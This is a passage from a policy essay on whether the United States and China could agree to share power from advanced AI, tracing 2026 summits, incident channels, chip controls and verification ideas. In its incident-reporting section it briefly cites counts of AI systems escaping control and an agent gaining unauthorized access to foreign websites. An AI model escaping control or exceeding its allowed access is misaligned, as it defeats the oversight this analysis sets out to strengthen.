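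The two governments could avoid most of this harm by making the agreement apply only if domination became possible, and by reserving a share for everyone else. If they were risk-averse, that share could be large. In the square-root example, the whole surplus of 4,900 units could go to other countries. Governments with linear utility would have no surplus to give away unless the agreement also prevented a disaster.

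Even if the United States and China could easily share with other countries, that alone would not give them a reason to do so. If the rest of the world got 10 per cent of the total, the average American or Chinese person would have over 30 times as much as the average person elsewhere. Everyone might still be rich if the total were enormous, but other countries would have little power to protect what they had.

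Seats in the body that runs the agreement would give other states a voice and let their votes settle disputes between the two powers, but may not give them much influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding other teams in early versions of their game and found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, rarely changed the outcome. Countries that make essential chips or equipment could demand substantial concessions, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Rivalry between two great powers has sometimes let smaller states bargain with both, and an agreement could remove that opportunity.

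### Guaranteeing authoritarian rule

A promise not to overthrow the other side's government would protect the Chinese Communist Party as well as the Chinese people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that each side would have to let a form of government it opposes continue indefinitely. That could be worse than tolerating a dictatorship today, because advanced AI might keep a regime in power permanently by helping its rulers watch everyone and replace disloyal soldiers.

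The best reply is that having no agreement could be worse. If each side has an even chance of dominating, there is a 50 per cent chance without an agreement that authoritarian rule will spread to the whole world. An agreement would confine it to part of the world and might also prevent a war. But this argument compares averages across the world. An agreement would do little for people who already live under authoritarian rule, and without it they would have some chance of being freed.

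The agreement's wording could help a little. The two countries could promise not to invade or subvert each other without promising to help each other's rulers stay in power. They could also promise to let people emigrate, which would give ordinary citizens a real choice between the two systems. But an authoritarian government would have strong reasons to refuse such a clause, and the other country might not admit everyone who wanted to come.

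Democracies would also need protection from their own leaders. Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. An agreement could require this of both countries' systems. But each government would interpret its own constitution, and a promise not to interfere would make it harder for the other government to object. If two dictators divided the world, they might protect each other's borders but offer people almost no more variety than a single dictator would.

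### Fixing the terms too early

Leaders would make lasting decisions about things they barely understand. Moorhouse worries less about a winner who regrets having insured against losing than about a leader who later sees that the reasoning was poor even given what people knew at the time. For instance, a government might give up most of its claim to space because it cannot imagine needing so much, and later think of many good uses for it. Societies stop children from signing long-term contracts for a similar reason.

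A cap, an expiry date or grounds for voiding the agreement could reduce the harm from such mistakes. Forethought's paper also suggests limiting what owners may do with their resources, for example by banning weapons or uses that others regard as seriously wrong. Each safeguard would weaken the agreement in some way.

A cap limits how much the agreement can change, and therefore how much damage a mistake can do. If the two countries divided only a tenth of future resources equally and the winner kept the rest, the loser would have 5 per cent of the total. In the 2016 model with a gap of 0.2, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 38 per cent with logarithmic utility, but only to 79 per cent with linear utility. Splitting everything equally would reduce the chance to zero in both cases. An expiry date would also weaken the agreement, because both sides could start racing again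 as it approached.

Either side could abuse the grounds for voiding the agreement. A weaker country that signs because it fears domination could always claim duress, and a winner could claim that its predecessors misunderstood the stakes. Moorhouse admits that no safeguard seems certain to prevent this and that strict ones would also block good deals. He favours introducing the most promising kinds of deal gradually.

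Refusing to sign could also leave the world with permanent terms, because if one country won, it could impose terms that nobody else could cancel. Two governments that each kept some power could at least renegotiate when they learned more. But they would have no need to change terms that suited them both, so people in their own countries or elsewhere could keep suffering from a mistake that neither government wanted to correct.

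## How close are the United States and China to such an agreement?

They are not close. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The United States also claimed there was an understanding that humans would stay involved in major military decisions. No official in either country appears to have publicly proposed sharing future power or resources. Officials could be exploring the idea privately, but publicly the United States has been tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips.

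### The September summit

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let them lapse for two years, as World Journal reported in *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors.

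The first detailed commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published an eight-point consensus whose seventh point covers AI. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese wording alongside the White House version, which is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Trump uses this term for AI in general, so it does not mean the talks concern systems far beyond human ability. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

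Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, raises the further problem of who decides that an incident is serious. Beijing insists on reciprocity and would resist a threshold that Washington set alone.

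Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious before the meeting. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). His attitude resembles that of Dulles in 1955, who saw no reason to bargain away a lead he expected to grow.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

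On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments agree on how capable a model is, which they would need to do to limit the gap between them. But Bessent presented the talks as a way to manage risks while the two countries compete, and warned against illusions about their differences.

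Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", as Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

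Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese accounts of the meeting mention human control of AI in general but no military pledge.

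The two governments were clearer in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* (2024). China had never made such a statement before, as KIOS noted in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Unless Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the 2024 statement remains the firmer commitment, although it covers much less.

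Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot wrongly told American intelligence analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst realized that the claim was baseless. People had started that operation, so a rule against autonomous attacks would not have prevented it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

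Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. But Trump has only two years left in office, and the private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill on the atomic bomb lost its force soon after Roosevelt died.

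The table compares the public commitments with the main parts of a power-sharing agreement.

| What an agreement would need | Where the governments stand in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A stated share for each side | No public proposal from either government |
| A common way to measure AI strength | An American expectation that they will exchange testing methods |
| Inspections of chips and data centres | No public commitment |
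| A way to deter or punish a breakout | No public commitment |
| A channel for disputes and accidents | Agreed in principle, with no public definition of an incident |
| Terms that bind later leaders | Joint announcements and leaders' statements, no treaty |

### Chips, regulation and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organizations rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

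These measures are close to the opposite of sharing computing power. The United States is restricting even rented computing power, even though it could usually cut off access. It does let China buy less advanced chips, but it could do that while still trying to stay ahead.

At the APEC summit, Trump said the United States led the world in super intelligence. He conceded that the technology had some bad elements but said he would not allow any "globalist regulation" that might control or stifle it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A joint body with a veto over new models would fall under that description. A promise to give the losing side a tenth of future income might not, since both countries could still develop AI as they liked. But such a promise would be worth little without inspections, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according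 to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### China's stated aims

Chinese officials talk more about sharing. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He described the dialogue with the United States as another way to make AI benefit everyone, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. China has also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and a fund to help developing countries use the technology. These proposals would share the benefits of AI but would not give other countries control over China's most advanced systems.

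China has less computing power than the United States, so it could gain a good deal from sharing and would have less to give up. Its statements are therefore weak evidence of what it would offer if it expected to win. Likewise, American reluctance might soften if American officials came to think they could lose.

Li Yan (2026), who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, comes closer to the language of power-sharing. In an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01 after the September summit, Li wrote that countries should share both the risks and the opportunities of AI, and that AI would not have a winner-takes-all outcome. Moorhouse's argument assumes the opposite. A government that accepted Li's view might cooperate on safety but would have little reason to insure itself against domination.

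Some American analysts also doubt that either country can dominate. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass predicts that neither will gain a decisive edge and that the two will develop AI side by side. The governments might therefore have to agree on whether there is a serious chance of a single winner before they negotiate over shares.

They might also disagree about who would win. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in building its own chips. Huxiu argues that the gap between the two countries' models has almost closed, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. American models still held the top six places on the same kind of ranking in September. These sources measure different things, and each country can find evidence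 that favours it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates cooperation. If both governments are confident of winning, they may find no split that satisfies both.

### What analysts think the talks can achieve

American analysts expect modest results from US-China talks on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan thinks Trump is willing to hold talks partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, that confidence may also make Trump unwilling to offer China a large share of power.

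McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reported that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each country explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it could do at home to reduce them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had expected a hotline, said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritized it.

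Chinese analysts disagree about how much to hope for. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete and warned against "excessive illusions". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more encouraged, because Trump still wanted stable relations after his party's losses in the midterm elections. He said officials should now carry out what the presidents had agreed. Li describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will slow down alone, and recommends red lines for the most dangerous behaviour and a system for reporting incidents.

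Progress on trade suggests that even simple exchanges move slowly. The two governments have agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no starting date. Dividing the future gains from AI would be far harder. Relations could also worsen after the new US Congress takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signalling they will press for stricter chip controls.

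### Steps that would bring an agreement nearer

Unofficial talks could help prepare for an agreement. R. David Edelman writes in the Brookings collection that such talks, which continued under presidents of both parties, helped produce the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Experts meeting privately could also discuss future shares of power without committing their governments, and no president would have to defend those discussions in public.

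#### Reporting incidents

Both governments could begin by making the incident channel work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. He suggested one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in the other country.

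The threshold for reporting incidents matters because minor ones are common. According to Huxiu, a British group counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If officials reported all of them, the important ones would be easy to miss.

By reporting promptly, each government would show that it could admit an embarrassing failure. The recipient could check reports about attacks on its own networks, but not whether the other side had concealed an accident inside a laboratory or a secret project. A report might also reveal how capable an AI system was, which gives both governments a reason to leave things out. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two governments can protect sensitive information.

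#### Measuring computing power

The governments could also agree on how to count computing power, even if they set no limits on it. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the two countries could verify future commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They recommend learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. A similar experiment for AI might let each side measure the activity of one data centre in the other country.

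Rented chips would be an early test of whether the two countries could agree on definitions. Suppose American companies own 9 units of computing power and Chinese companies own 1, and the Chinese companies rent another unit from the Americans. The ratio is nine to one if computing power is counted by owner, but four to one if it is counted by user. In negotiations over a fixed ratio, each government would prefer the method that gave it more room to grow.

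A successful experiment would show that the instruments worked and that both governments were willing to admit inspectors, but it would not reveal hidden data centres or show whose algorithms were better. The governments should agree on the method before exchanging complete totals, because the totals could make the likely winner clearer.

#### A public assurance

Brundage and Werner also think the United States should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilize the Chinese government. They fear that China's leaders might neglect safety or even go to war if they saw American AI as a threat to their government's survival. The two presidents could go further and jointly declare that neither country will use AI to overthrow the other's government.

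Such a declaration would be a better sign if both governments published the same words, as they largely did on nuclear weapons in 2024. It would show that an American president was willing to accept criticism for tolerating Communist Party rule and that Beijing was willing to make the same promise about the American system, though not that either government meant to keep it.

The declaration would be the step closest to power-sharing, because it would limit what a winner could do to a loser. It would protect the loser only if it still applied after one country gained a decisive strategic advantage. To agree on that, both governments would have to discuss the possibility openly, which neither much wants to do while it hopes to win.
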